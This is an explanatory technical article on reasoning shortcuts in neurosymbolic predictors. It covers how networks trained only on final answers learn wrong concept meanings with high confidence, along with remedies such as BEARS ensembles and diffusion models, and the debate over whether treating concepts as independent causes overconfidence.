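Users of a knowledge graph can agree on what "works for" means, but in a neurosymbolic predictor, a network learns during training which images count as "pedestrian" and which as "red light". The network can learn the wrong meanings and still give only correct answers, and it then usually assigns high confidence to the wrong concepts.

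### Learning concepts from the final answer

Labelling every object in a photograph is expensive, while the correct action for a car is a single label. Developers of neurosymbolic predictors therefore usually label only the final answer and let the network learn the concepts through the rules. DeepProbLog does this in four steps, which it repeats over the training images:

1. The network assigns a probability to each concept, such as 0.3 to "red light" and 0.2 to "pedestrian".
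2. The rules turn these into a probability for each answer by weighted model counting. If either concept means "stop", that answer gets 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.
3. If the label is "stop", the program works out how a small change in each of the network's parameters would change log 0.44.
4. It adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that raises this logarithm.

Training therefore maximises the average, over all images, of

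log P(correct answer | image) = log Σ P(combination of concepts | image),

where the sum covers every combination of concepts that leads to the correct answer. The formula contains no term for whether the concepts themselves are right.

BDD-OIA, a benchmark of frames from driving videos, is the standard realistic test. Each frame has labels for four actions (go forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and 21 concepts. Nine of the concepts concern going forward or stopping, and six concern each turn. Researchers who study how predictors learn concepts train on the action labels and use the concept labels only to check the result. The training set has about 16,000 frames and the test set about 4,500.

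### A wrong meaning that gives the right answers

Suppose the rule is that a red light or a pedestrian means "stop", and the network outputs "red light" for both. The car still stops in every scene where it should. More training data would not correct the network, even if it covered every combination of lights and pedestrians, because reading a pedestrian as a red light gives the right answer in all of them.

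Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut: the predictor gives accurate answers that obey the rules, but its concepts have the wrong meaning. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts do no harm if users need only correct answers of the kind the network saw in training, but can cause errors when someone reuses the concepts. Their example is a new rule that lets an ambulance cross a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. If the network gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.99 for "red light" and 0.01 for "pedestrian", the ambulance drives on with a probability of 0.99.

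The same error makes the car's explanations wrong, since it would report that it stopped for a red light that isn't there. It also undermines formal verification of the kind Manginas and colleagues perform, because a proof that the car always stops for a "pedestrian" covers only what the network classifies as a pedestrian.

### Four causes, and how many wrong readings each allows

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rules, the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture. Their formula for counting shortcuts contains all four. Let g be what is really in a scene and α(g) what the network reports. Then

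number of shortcuts = number of learnable readings α with rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every scene g in the training data, minus 1.

The 1 is the intended reading. With two concepts there are four kinds of scene: clear, red light only, pedestrian only, and both. The network has to read a clear scene as clear, because any other reading means "stop". It can read each of the other three as any of the three combinations that mean "stop", which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings, 26 of them wrong. The count changes with the setup:

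| Change to the setup | Cause it acts on | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26 |
| No training scene contains both a red light and a pedestrian | Data | 35 |
| Each of the four kinds of scene has its own answer | Rules | 0 |
| The network also trains on ambulances in emergencies, which stop only for pedestrians | Rules | 3 |
| Training penalises the network for reading two kinds of scene alike | Objective | 5 |
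| One network sees only the traffic light, another only the pedestrian | Architecture | 0 |

The three shortcuts that remain with the ambulance data concern only whether there is also a red light when a pedestrian is present, which doesn't affect the answer for either vehicle. The five that remain with the penalty include one that completely swaps pedestrians and red lights.

These repairs are harder to apply to real street scenes. The usual way to penalise identical readings is to make the system rebuild the image from its concepts, which is impractical for a dashcam photograph. Using separate networks requires locating each object in the image, and the tools that do this also make mistakes. Adding a rule can be easier. If the rules state that a light cannot be red and green at once, the network can no longer read a pedestrian beside a green light as a red light. But somebody has to notice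 the ambiguity first, and some tasks don't allow extra rules. For example, adding a constraint to ordinary addition would change what addition means.

### Why the wrong concepts come with high confidence

The training objective rewards certainty about the answer, and the easiest way to become certain of "stop" is to become certain of one concept. Take again an image with the label "stop", where the network gives "red light" 0.3 and "pedestrian" 0.2. If P is the probability of "stop", the adjustment to each concept's logit is proportional to

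pᵢ × (1 − P) / P,

where pᵢ is the concept's current probability. The push on "red light" is therefore one and a half times as strong as the push on "pedestrian", although the image may show a pedestrian. The gap widens with each step. Once "red light" reaches 0.95, P is at least 0.95 and the factor (1 − P)/P is about 0.05, so "pedestrian" hardly moves any more. A small initial difference, perhaps from the random starting weights, can thus end as near certainty about the wrong concept. An undecided network with both concepts at 0.5 would give "stop" only 0.75, so training would keep pushing until one concept was nearly certain, though researchers dispute how much of the blame belongs to treating the concepts as independent.

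Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) measured the result on BDD-OIA in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*. DeepProbLog's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 72% for the actions and 34% for the concepts. Its ECE was 8% for the actions and 84% for the concepts. Poor visual features are an unlikely explanation for the weak concept results, because the network used features from an object detector already tuned on driving scenes.

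Their simpler test, MNIST-Half, shows exactly what goes wrong. The network learns to read handwritten digits from 0 to 4, but the training data contain only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Three readings fit all of them:

| Digit in the image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| First shortcut | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Second shortcut | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

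DeepProbLog got 98% of these sums right but only 43% of the digits. Either shortcut would produce this figure. If the sums are equally common and the digits appear in either order, 6 of every 14 digits are a 0 or a 1, which is 43%. Of the 18 ordered pairs that did not occur in training, such as 1 + 3, both shortcuts give the right answer only for 1 + 1. DeepProbLog's measured accuracy on these pairs was 6%. Its ECE for the answers was 2% on the familiar sums and 92% on the unfamiliar ones, so good calibration during ordinary testing did not reveal the problem.

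### An ensemble that disagrees on purpose

Marconato and colleagues do not try to remove the shortcuts. Their method, BEARS, aims to make the network unsure of the concepts that a shortcut could affect, without any concept labels. It trains several networks one after another and gives each a reason to differ from those before it. Network number t maximises

log P(correct answer) + γ₁ × KL(pₜ ‖ average of p₁ … pₜ) + γ₂ × H(pₜ).

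The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the network's distribution over concepts, pₜ, is from the ensemble's average so far. H is the entropy, which is higher when the network spreads its probability more evenly. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ determine how much these terms count relative to accuracy on the answer.

Suppose the first network classifies a pedestrian as "red light only" with certainty. If the second does the same, its KL term is zero. If the second classifies the image as "pedestrian only", the term reaches log 2, the maximum for two networks, and "stop" is still certain. BEARS then averages the two networks, giving each reading a probability of 50%. Both networks must recognize a green light correctly to give the right answers, so they agree on it and the confidence stays high. In the ambulance example, the ensemble would give "drive on" a probability of 50%, low enough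 for a sensible threshold to hand the decision to a person.

The weights need careful tuning, because if they are too small, all the networks learn the same shortcut, and if they are too large, the networks differ but give poor answers. Marconato and colleagues used five networks for most tasks and 20 for BDD-OIA, which has many more possible shortcuts. Training time grows in proportion to the number of networks, and each one also trains more slowly. On MNIST-Half, the last of the five networks took 0.073 seconds per batch, compared with 0.011 for plain DeepProbLog.

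They tested BEARS on BDD-OIA, MNIST-Half, a similar task called MNIST-Even-Odd, and Kandinsky, in which the system has to find a shared pattern in images of coloured shapes. Besides DeepProbLog, they used two systems that bring rules into training differently. The Semantic Loss adds a penalty for breaking the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks translate the rules into fuzzy logic. The competing methods were:

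- MC dropout, which averages 30 runs of one network with random neurons switched off.
- The Laplace approximation, which treats the trained weights of one layer as the centre of a bell curve and averages over samples from it.
- A probabilistic concept bottleneck, a network that outputs a bell curve for each concept instead of a single score.
- Deep ensembles, which also combine several different networks but take no account of the rules when making them differ.

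The table gives the ECE with DeepProbLog. "Unseen sums" are those that did not occur in training.

| Method | Concepts, BDD-OIA | Concepts, MNIST-Half | Concepts, MNIST-Half, unseen sums | Answers, MNIST-Half, unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 84% | 69% | 87% | 92% |
| with MC dropout | 83% | 69% | 86% | 91% |
| with Laplace approximation | 85% | 65% | 82% | 87% |
| with probabilistic bottleneck | 68% | 64% | 80% | 86% |
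| with deep ensemble | 79% | 64% | 77% | 83% |
| with BEARS | 58% | 37% | 38% | 39% |

The methods that explore small variations of one trained network barely helped, since those variations usually keep the same shortcut. Ordinary ensembles did little better, although they were the most robust method in the image tests by Ovadia and colleagues. Unless training pushes the networks to represent the concepts differently, they can all learn the same wrong interpretation.

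The percentages are safer for comparing methods than as literal gaps between confidence and accuracy. A network that was certain of every digit and right about 39% of them would have an ECE of 61%, so 87% seems too high for single digits. On BDD-OIA, the overall figure after the repair is 58%, which cannot be the average of the figures for the three groups of concepts (14%, 10% and 2%). The BDD-OIA result also depends on more than disagreement, because the entropy term, which directly rewards each network for being unsure, had ten times the weight of the KL term.

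### What remains wrong after the repair

BEARS changes the model's confidence but doesn't correct its errors. On MNIST-Half, the ensemble still got only 43% of the digits right on familiar sums and 39% on unseen ones, and it got only 6% of the unseen sums right. With an ECE of 39%, its average confidence in the unseen sums could be as high as 45%. That would warn users much better than DeepProbLog alone, whose average confidence was about 98%, but the ensemble would still be badly overconfident.

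The repair can also worsen some results on familiar inputs. The ECE for the answers rose from 2% to 9% on MNIST-Half and from 11% to 21% on MNIST-Even-Odd, though accuracy on MNIST-Even-Odd rose from 71% to 93%. On BDD-OIA, the F1 score fell from 72% to 70% for actions but rose from 34% to 42% for concepts.

How much BEARS helps the answers depends on how the model produces them. A model trained with the Semantic Loss uses the rules only during training, and a network predicts the answer directly. On unseen sums, BEARS cut this model's concept ECE from 88% to 37%, but the ECE of its answers fell only from 95% to 75%, and only 1% of those answers were right.

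### What concept labels achieve and cost

Labelling the concepts directly is the most reliable way to prevent these shortcuts, because training then penalizes the network for classifying a pedestrian as a red light. In the worst case, though, a flexible network can fit the labels on the combinations of concepts it has seen and still misclassify concepts in other combinations. Ruling that out would require labels for every combination. The 21 yes-or-no concepts in BDD-OIA have 2²¹ combinations (about two million), over a hundred times the number of training frames. Many of them never occur on a road, but the labelled ones cover only a small part of those that might.

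According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, concept labels prevented all shortcuts on digit sums, Kandinsky patterns and a task with rendered objects, but not on BDD-OIA. The three other strategies it lists as tested on BDD-OIA also failed to prevent all shortcuts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia proposed one of these in 2025. It needs only a few labelled examples per concept, and the network assigns each image to the concept whose examples the image most resembles. This reduces the number of shortcuts as much as full labelling does if the concepts form separate clusters in the network's internal representation, which may not be the case for street scenes.

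Uncertainty can also help choose which objects to label. On Kandinsky, Marconato and colleagues first labelled ten red squares, then repeatedly labelled the ten objects whose concepts had the highest entropy. With BEARS, the concepts were more than 90% accurate after 50 labels. With DeepProbLog's own uncertainty, accuracy levelled off at about 75%, the same as with objects chosen at random, because high entropy doesn't reveal mistakes that a network makes confidently.

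Large pretrained models could supply the labels at little cost, but they sometimes misidentify basic concepts. Marra and colleagues note that a network trained on such labels may learn wrong meanings for concepts along with the useful knowledge.

### Calibration and attacks compared with purely neural models

Shortcuts are one reason to ask whether adding rules makes a system more trustworthy overall. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without rules on six tasks. Each pair shared the same basic network. One version passed the network's outputs to a program in Scallop, a rule language that saves time by considering only the k most probable ways of deriving each answer. The other learned the whole task from data.

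They also attacked every model by searching for the tiny input changes that would do the most damage. The attack had full access to the model, including the rules. The table uses the Scallop models with k = 3. The last column gives the share of its accuracy that each model lost under attack. Only the two figures within a cell are comparable, because the permitted changes differed between tasks.

| Task | Accuracy, neural / with rules | ECE of answers, neural / with rules | Accuracy lost to attack, neural / with rules |
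|---|---|---|---|
| Add five handwritten digits | 28% / 96% | 34.5% / 3.0% | 99% / 10% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 98% / 98% | 2.1% / 1.7% | 31% / 9% |
| Classify small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 77% / 71% | 12.7% / 16.4% | 97% / 94% |
| Identify leaves by shape, edge and texture | 86% / 82% | 6.6% / 7.5% | 60% / 71% |
| Decide whether a path joins two dots (Pathfinder) | 73% / 73% | 3.6% / 3.8% | 71% / 99% |
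| Recognise spoken words from their sounds | 86% / 85% | 4.7% / 8.4% | 66% / 87% |

Rules helped on tasks that really are arithmetic. The counting task is the fairest evidence, because both models were equally accurate before the attack and the model with rules lost far less accuracy under it. With only 5% of the training data, the model with rules reached 92% accuracy on sums of three digits, compared with 18% for the neural model. Even on digits, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any single confidence bin was usually wider for the model with rules. Richards and colleagues attribute this to Scallop's output probabilities, which need not add up to 1.

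On photographs, leaves and speech, the neural models were better calibrated. The rules for photographs linked each class to general properties, such as being a means of transport or having wheels, but a photograph of a plane in flight may not show its wheels. On speech, using 15 or 20 derivations in Scallop brought its ECE close to the neural model's, but the attack still removed over 80% of the accuracy.

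The network learned a shortcut on Pathfinder. It had to score 1,024 possible dots and 1,984 possible connections in each image, but the only label was whether a path existed. Richards and colleagues plotted these scores and found almost the same pattern in every image. The network had learned a fixed circuit and switched one dot on or off to indicate whether a path existed, regardless of where the real dots were. Accuracy and calibration matched the neural model's, so the problem didn't show up in either measure. It did show up under the attack, since changing the answer probably required changing only that one dot.

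Richards and colleagues conclude that models with shortcuts are more vulnerable to attack, but they found a shortcut in only one task. The leaf and speech models had no known shortcut but were also more vulnerable than their neural counterparts. The researchers measured the calibration of the answers but not of the concepts, where BEARS found the largest errors.

### Finding shortcuts before they matter

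Shortcuts come partly from the rules and the data, so developers can look for them before training. The number of possible readings grows too fast for developers to check each one, so countrss, a tool Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024, translates the conditions on a reading into one logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, the tool must assume that the network processes each object separately, because otherwise the formula becomes too large for current solvers.

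Takemura and colleagues (2026) ask only whether any shortcut exists, using a program that checks whether the rules and the observed answers leave exactly one possible reading. They also identify a quick test that every shortcut-free task must pass: swapping two concept values in a valid reading must never produce another valid reading. The street scene fails because swapping "red light" and "pedestrian" leaves every answer unchanged. A task can pass this test and still have shortcuts. In MNIST-Half, no swap of two digits turns one valid reading into another, but two shortcuts still exist.

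A developer without concept labels can train several networks and compare their concepts on the same images. If the networks answer accurately but disagree about the concepts, the concepts are ambiguous. Agreement is only weak evidence that the concepts are correct, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut. Checking a network's concepts against even a small set of labelled images gives firmer evidence, particularly if the set includes scenes with a pedestrian and no red light.

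Reasoning shortcuts are harder to prevent when the system also learns its rules, because it can then pair wrong concepts with wrong rules whose errors cancel out. Bortolotti and colleagues showed in 2025 that these joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones, and that labelling the concepts does not guarantee that the system learns the right rules. In 2026 Marra and colleagues still named shared meaning between networks and rules as one of the field's two major challenges, alongside the amount of computation required.

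## Does treating concepts as independent cause overconfidence?

Most neurosymbolic predictors give each concept its own probability and multiply these probabilities together. DeepProbLog worked this way in the BEARS tests, where it became almost certain of the wrong concepts. Since 2024, researchers have disputed whether this design causes the false certainty. One group proved that such predictors cannot express some kinds of uncertainty. Another replied that the first group's main example left out half of the training data, and that a more general model did worse on the same example.

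### One traffic light, three possible scenes

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use a traffic light with a red and a green lamp and a rule that both are never on at once. The rule leaves three possible scenes: only red, only green, or neither. It gives no hint which of them is correct, so they argue that a network should be able to divide its probability among all three.

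The usual way to train a network with such a rule is the semantic loss, a name that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds, which weighted model counting supplies:

semantic loss = −log P(rule holds | image).

The loss is zero when the rule is certain to hold, and it grows as the rule becomes less probable. DeepProbLog's training objective is the same quantity with the opposite sign, where the rule is "the answer is correct". If the network treats the lamps as independent and gives them probabilities r and g, the rule holds with probability 1 − r × g.

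| P(red) | P(green) | P(rule holds) | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The loss reaches zero only if r or g is exactly 0, so the network must assign probability 1 to one particular lamp being off. It cannot represent that one of the two is on while leaving open which one. A network that assigned probabilities to whole scenes could also reach zero loss by giving "only red" and "only green" 0.5 each and "both" 0.

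In the second row of the table, the lamps exclude each other, so their covariance is negative and the product r × g overstates the probability that both are on. A network that gives each lamp a probability of 0.5 therefore gives the rule only 0.75. Training raises that figure by driving one lamp's probability to zero, usually the less probable lamp's, so underconfidence in the rule leads to overconfidence about a concept. For example, when red is at 0.9 and green is at 0.8, the downward push on green's logit is twice as strong as the push on red's.

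### Implicants

Van Krieken and colleagues extend this result to all rules using implicants, a notion from logic. An implicant of a rule fixes the values of some concepts so that the rule holds whatever the others are. "Red is off" is an implicant of the traffic-light rule, because the rule then holds whether green is on or off. "Green is off" is another. Fixing both lamps in any of the three permitted ways also gives an implicant, but "both off" is redundant because fixing either lamp as off is enough.

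Their theorem is that an independent model gives a rule probability 1 if and only if the concepts it is certain about form an implicant. This is because an independent model gives nonzero probability to every combination of values for the concepts it is unsure about. If one of those combinations breaks the rule, the rule's probability is below 1. If none does, the concepts the model is certain about guarantee that the rule holds, so they form an implicant.

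How much doubt the model can keep depends on the rule:

| Rule | Smallest implicants | Doubt that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green are not both on | "red off", "green off" | About the other lamp |
| There is a red light or a pedestrian | "red light", "pedestrian" | About the other concept |
| Exactly one of two digits is a 1 | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | None |
| Two digits add up to 9 | Ten pairs, from (0, 9) to (9, 0) | None |

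Rules of the last two kinds also make training harder. On the straight path from (1, 0) to (0, 1), both probabilities pass through 0.5, where the rule holds only half the time. A network that has converged to one solution would have to go through a higher loss to reach another.

Applying the rule after the network has produced its probabilities helps only before training has finished. If each lamp has a probability of 0.5, removing the forbidden scene and rescaling gives each of the other three scenes a probability of one third. Once the semantic loss is zero, the forbidden scene already has zero probability, so removing it and rescaling changes nothing.

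Some versions of fuzzy logic avoid this pressure toward overconfidence. If r and g are the predicted probabilities that the red and green lamps are lit, the Łukasiewicz version scores the traffic-light rule as the smaller of 1 and 2 − r − g, which is already 1 when both probabilities are 0.5. Training on the rule then doesn't push either prediction toward certainty, but it also gives no further signal, and treating the lamps as independent still gives the forbidden scene, with both lit, a probability of 0.25.

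### The reply: train on violations too

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, objected that the traffic-light example includes only images that obey the rule. In its original form, the semantic loss for a yes-or-no label also covers images that break the rule, for which the loss is −log(1 − P(rule holds)).

The experiment represented each lamp of the traffic light with a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off. One network classified the red lamp's image and another the green lamp's. DeepProbLog trained them on 3,200 pairs of images, each labelled only with whether it obeyed the rule. The experiment also tested the loss without violations, and a single network whose softmax divided its probability among the four scenes.

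| Setup | Reading of pairs that obey the rule | Reading of pairs that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent networks, both kinds of pair | Correct | Correct |
| Two independent networks, only pairs that obey | Both lamps off | Both lamps off |
| One softmax over the four scenes, both kinds of pair | One permitted scene dominates, whatever the images show | Correct |

The middle row reproduces the bias from 2024. A model that reads every lamp as off satisfies the rule without recognising anything. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a model satisfies "if P then Q" by always outputting "not P".

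The last row is more surprising, because this network can represent any division of probability among the scenes. Zombori and colleagues had already proved why it fails in the case of a single-layer network. As with "red light" and "pedestrian" under the stopping rule, training pushes up each permitted scene in proportion to its current probability, so whichever starts ahead ends up with nearly all the probability. This feedback therefore does not depend on treating concepts as independent.

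The 2024 paper contained a milder version of this result. van Krieken and colleagues trained a four-way softmax on the traffic-light rule from many starting points. The solutions were more spread out than those of the independent model, but each still gave one scene a probability close to 1. Adding an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 spread the solutions almost evenly. With a weight of 0.1, all of them gave each permitted scene a probability close to one third. The same bonus did not help the independent model, which at 0.1 settled on a solution that gave the forbidden scene a probability of 0.023. van Krieken and colleagues expect the right weight to be very hard to find in practice.

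The experiments are consistent with the theorem about implicants, because the label "breaks the rule" is itself a rule, "both lamps are on", with a single implicant. The independent networks in the first row were also nearly certain about each image, but they were right, because a violation has only one explanation. From violations, the networks learn what a lit lamp looks like. If a pair obeys the rule and contains one lit lamp, the other lamp must then be off. The reply shows that certainty does no harm when the data allow only one interpretation, and that independence can help a network find it.

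### Twenty networks and two swapped digits

The four researchers who began the dispute replied in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) with a task whose labels allow more than one reading of the images. The task uses pairs of images that each show a 0 or a 1, labelled with whether the two digits differ (the XOR, or "exclusive or", function). The data include both kinds of label, and a network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets them all right.

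They trained an independent model 20 times from different random starting points. All 20 runs learned to give the right answers, with an average accuracy of 99.8%, but 11 had swapped 0 and 1. Accuracy on the digits averaged 45% because nine runs were almost always right and 11 almost always wrong. The average ECE for the digits was 55% for the same reason.

Since the labels cannot show whether the digits are swapped, a sensible model would give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each when the digits differ. An independent model cannot do this. Let a be the probability that the first digit is a 1 and b the probability that the second is. The model would need

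(1 − a) × b = 0.5, a × (1 − b) = 0.5 and a × b = 0.

The last condition requires a or b to be 0. If a is 0, the second product is 0 instead of 0.5, and if b is 0, the first product is 0 instead of 0.5. The closest the model can get is a = b = 0.5, which gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. The probability that the digits differ is then 0.5, so the model can no longer answer the question it was trained on.

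The difference matters when another rule uses the digits. Suppose the images show a 0 and then a 1:

| Statement | True? | Independent model, digits swapped | Independent model, undecided | Joint model, undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The digits differ | Yes | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| At least one digit is a 1 | Yes | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Both digits are 1 | No | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The first digit is a 1 | No | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

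The joint model, which assigns probabilities to pairs of digits, is uncertain only about the statement that the labels don't determine. The undecided independent model is uncertain about all four. The swapped model is certain about all four and gets only the last one wrong, so its error is easy to overlook. If both images showed a 0, it would be wrong about the second and third statements too.

### A joint model also needs the right loss

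The semantic loss does not lead a joint model to this 50-50 division. When the digits differ, the loss is −log(p₀₁ + p₁₀), where p₀₁ and p₁₀ are the probabilities of the two readings. It is zero for any division that adds up to 1, including complete certainty. van Krieken and colleagues therefore used a loss that measures the distance to an equal division among all the readings that fit the label. Apart from a constant, it is

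−½ log p₀₁ − ½ log p₁₀,

which is smallest when both probabilities are 0.5. With this loss, the joint model learned to answer correctly and to divide its probability equally between the two readings.

An independent model learns nothing from the same loss. Substituting the products above gives −½ log[a(1 − a)] − ½ log[b(1 − b)], and the expression is the same for pairs of equal digits. It is smallest at a = b = 0.5 for every image and label.

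The researchers compared both losses on the digit pairs and on the traffic light with violations included. They also tested an autoregressive model, which predicts the first digit and then the second given the first. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

| Model | Loss | Traffic light: concepts right | Traffic light: ECE of concepts | Digit pairs: concepts right | Digit pairs: ECE of concepts |
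|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Semantic | 99.9% | 0.2% | 45% | 55% |
| Independent | Equal division | 46% | 30% | 46% | 29% |
| Joint | Semantic | 69% | 30% | 54% | 45% |
| Joint | Equal division | 76% | 0.8% | 46% | 7% |
| Autoregressive | Semantic | 99.9% | 0.1% | 45% | 55% |
| Autoregressive | Equal division | 89% | 15% | 51% | 10% |

The joint model with the equal-division loss is well calibrated on both tasks, but on the traffic light it doesn't learn all that it could from the data. It gets about 75% of the lamps right, as would a model that read every permitted pair as "both off". The joint model has a separate output for each scene, so nothing in its design reflects the fact that the green lamp is off in both "only red" and "neither". The independent model has this built in, because it uses the same network to read a lamp whatever the other lamp shows.

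The autoregressive model can do well on either task, but it needs a different loss for each. With the semantic loss, it solves the traffic light task but swaps the digits as often as the independent model does. With the equal-division loss, it expresses the doubt about the digits but is needlessly unsure about the lamps. To choose the right loss, a developer would have to know in advance whether the data determine the concepts, which tools such as countrss can sometimes establish. Versions of the model in which the second prediction had full access to both images became overconfident on the traffic light task, so the researchers reduced the first image to a single number for that prediction.

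### When independence does no harm

The 2025 paper also proves when an independent model can express the uncertainty that shortcuts create. The model can represent every possible weighting of the shortcuts only if, for each true scene, the data are consistent with only one reading, or with two that differ in a single concept.

The driving example shows both outcomes. Under the rule "stop for a red light or a pedestrian", a scene with only a pedestrian can be read as a red light, a pedestrian or both. To reach zero loss, an independent network has to become certain of one of the concepts, and it may be the wrong one. Once training includes ambulances that stop only for pedestrians, only the red light remains uncertain. An independent network can then give "pedestrian" 1 and "red light" 0.5 and still have zero loss. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026)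 states that an independent model commits to one of the possible readings without evidence. This is true of the first case but need not be true of the second.

In both digit experiments, the images are clear enough for a person to read every concept. In traffic, a parked van may hide part of the scene, or glare may leave it clear that one lamp is lit but not which one. The correct probabilities are then dependent even if the network has learned the concepts perfectly, and training on violations does not remove this uncertainty. van Krieken and colleagues identify such partly hidden scenes as a gap in current benchmarks, so there is little evidence on how much harm the independence assumption does there.

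The two groups' results are therefore compatible. The theorems show that independent models cannot represent some kinds of uncertainty, however large the network. The experiments of Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires show that this limit need not matter if the labels determine the concepts, and that a joint model can be worse. The claim in their title is too broad, because the digit pairs include labels that determine the concepts and labels that do not, and an independent model still fails on them. The claim that independence causes overconfidence is also too broad, since joint and autoregressive models trained with the semantic loss had ECEs of 45% and 55% on the same pairs. Independence rules out the well-calibrated solution, and the semantic loss does not steer a more flexible model toward it.

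Marra and colleagues reach a similar position in November 2026, arguing that the negative results apply only to systems that impose independence. Many systems still do, and *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) describes using a separate classifier for each concept as common practice.

### Adding dependence, and what it costs

The least disruptive remedy is to add a variable to the program. For the digit pairs, a programmer could add an uncertain fact, "the readings are swapped", with probability 0.5. The network reads the digits independently, and the program reverses both readings if the fact is true. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) then each have probability 0.5, although all the basic facts are independent. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires point out that DeepProbLog can represent any distribution in this way. van Krieken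 and colleagues answer that the standard benchmarks come with fixed programs that contain no such variables. The programmer also has to foresee the ambiguity, and each added yes-or-no variable can double the number of worlds. The semantic loss also doesn't keep the new probability at 0.5, because the answers are right whether or not the readings are swapped.

Another option is a mixture, which averages several independent models, as BEARS does. Two models are enough for the digit pairs. Van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2024 that giving some probability to every permitted world takes as many models as there are implicants in the smallest set that covers those worlds. That is 10 models for two digits that add up to 9, 100 for two two-digit numbers that add up to 99, and 10,000 for two four-digit numbers that add up to 9,999. A system that only has to cover the shortcuts may need far fewer.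 In MNIST-Half, for example, only three readings of the digits fit the training sums.

Probabilistic circuits store large mixtures more compactly by nesting small sums and products inside larger ones. A program can compute a conclusion's probability in one pass through the circuit, but it must first compile the rule into a circuit with a matching structure. Marra and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the size of the compiled circuit grows exponentially with the size of the rule. Autoregressive models avoid a fixed structure, but each concept's probability depends on the values of earlier concepts, so adding up the probabilities of all the permitted worlds is generally intractable.

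van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, use independence only for small steps. Their model produces a set of concepts as follows:

1. It starts with every concept hidden.
2. The network predicts each hidden concept separately, given the image and the concepts already revealed.
3. The model draws values from these predictions and reveals some of them.
4. It repeats the last two steps until no concept is hidden, and the program derives an answer from the result.

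For the digit pairs, the model would choose 0 or 1 for the first digit with equal probability, and the first digit would then determine the second. The model repeats this procedure several times and returns the most frequent answer. During training, it samples concepts that fit the label, hides some of them and learns to restore them. An entropy term encourages it to cover all the combinations that fit.

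The table compares this model with DeepProbLog and with BEARS built on DeepProbLog. On the digit tasks, the model uses the label-aware version of the entropy term, which requires a compiled circuit. On BDD-OIA, it uses a simpler version, and the "concepts right" column gives an F1 score.

| Task | Measure | DeepProbLog | BEARS | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | Concepts right | 43% | 43% | 71% |
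| MNIST-Half | ECE of concepts | 69% | 37% | 5% |
| MNIST-Half, unseen sums | Answers right | 6% | 6% | 28% |
| MNIST-Even-Odd | Concepts right | 0.4% | 0.5% | 20% |
| MNIST-Even-Odd | ECE of concepts | 81% | 29% | 3% |
| BDD-OIA | Concepts right | 10% | 19% | 19% |
| BDD-OIA | ECE of concepts | 39% | 16% | 19% |

On the digit tasks, the diffusion model is much better calibrated than BEARS. Its gain in accuracy on MNIST-Half is harder to explain, because the training sums fit all three readings equally well. Something other than the data, perhaps the way the network represents images, must favour the right one. On MNIST-Even-Odd, the model is well calibrated but still misreads four digits in five, and almost none of its answers to unseen sums are right. The paper reports the same concept ECE on unseen sums for both digit tasks, 11.17% with the same spread, which may be a copying error.

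BEARS was slightly better calibrated on street scenes, so the advantage on digits did not carry over. DeepProbLog's concept ECE of 39% also differs greatly from the 84% in the BEARS paper, so only figures from the same comparison are much use for judging the methods.

The model scales well. In one test, it had to estimate the cost of crossing each cell of a 30 × 30 map, with five possible costs per cell, from a picture of the map and examples of the lowest-cost path. It found the correct path in 97% of cases, compared with 81% for the best neurosymbolic method that treated the costs as independent. But the method needs either a compact circuit for the rules or an answer that splits into parts, such as the digits of a sum. The results also depended heavily on the weights of the terms in its loss, and the researchers had to approximate the entropy term.

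*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) keeps the concepts independent and instead adds expert rules to the training loss. A reading that breaks a rule loses weight but remains possible, so one faulty rule cannot exclude the correct reading. The rules helped the network choose the right reading more often, but did not make it less certain when it chose a wrong one. On a version of BDD-OIA with six concepts, they raised the F1 score for the concepts from 0.31 to 0.36, but the ECE stayed at 35%. An ensemble of three networks trained with BEARS had an ECE of 18%, and a network trained on concept labels had 13%. The rules helped most on sums of two digits, where the F1 score rose from 0.22 to 0.50, but the ECE also rose, from 14% to 18%.

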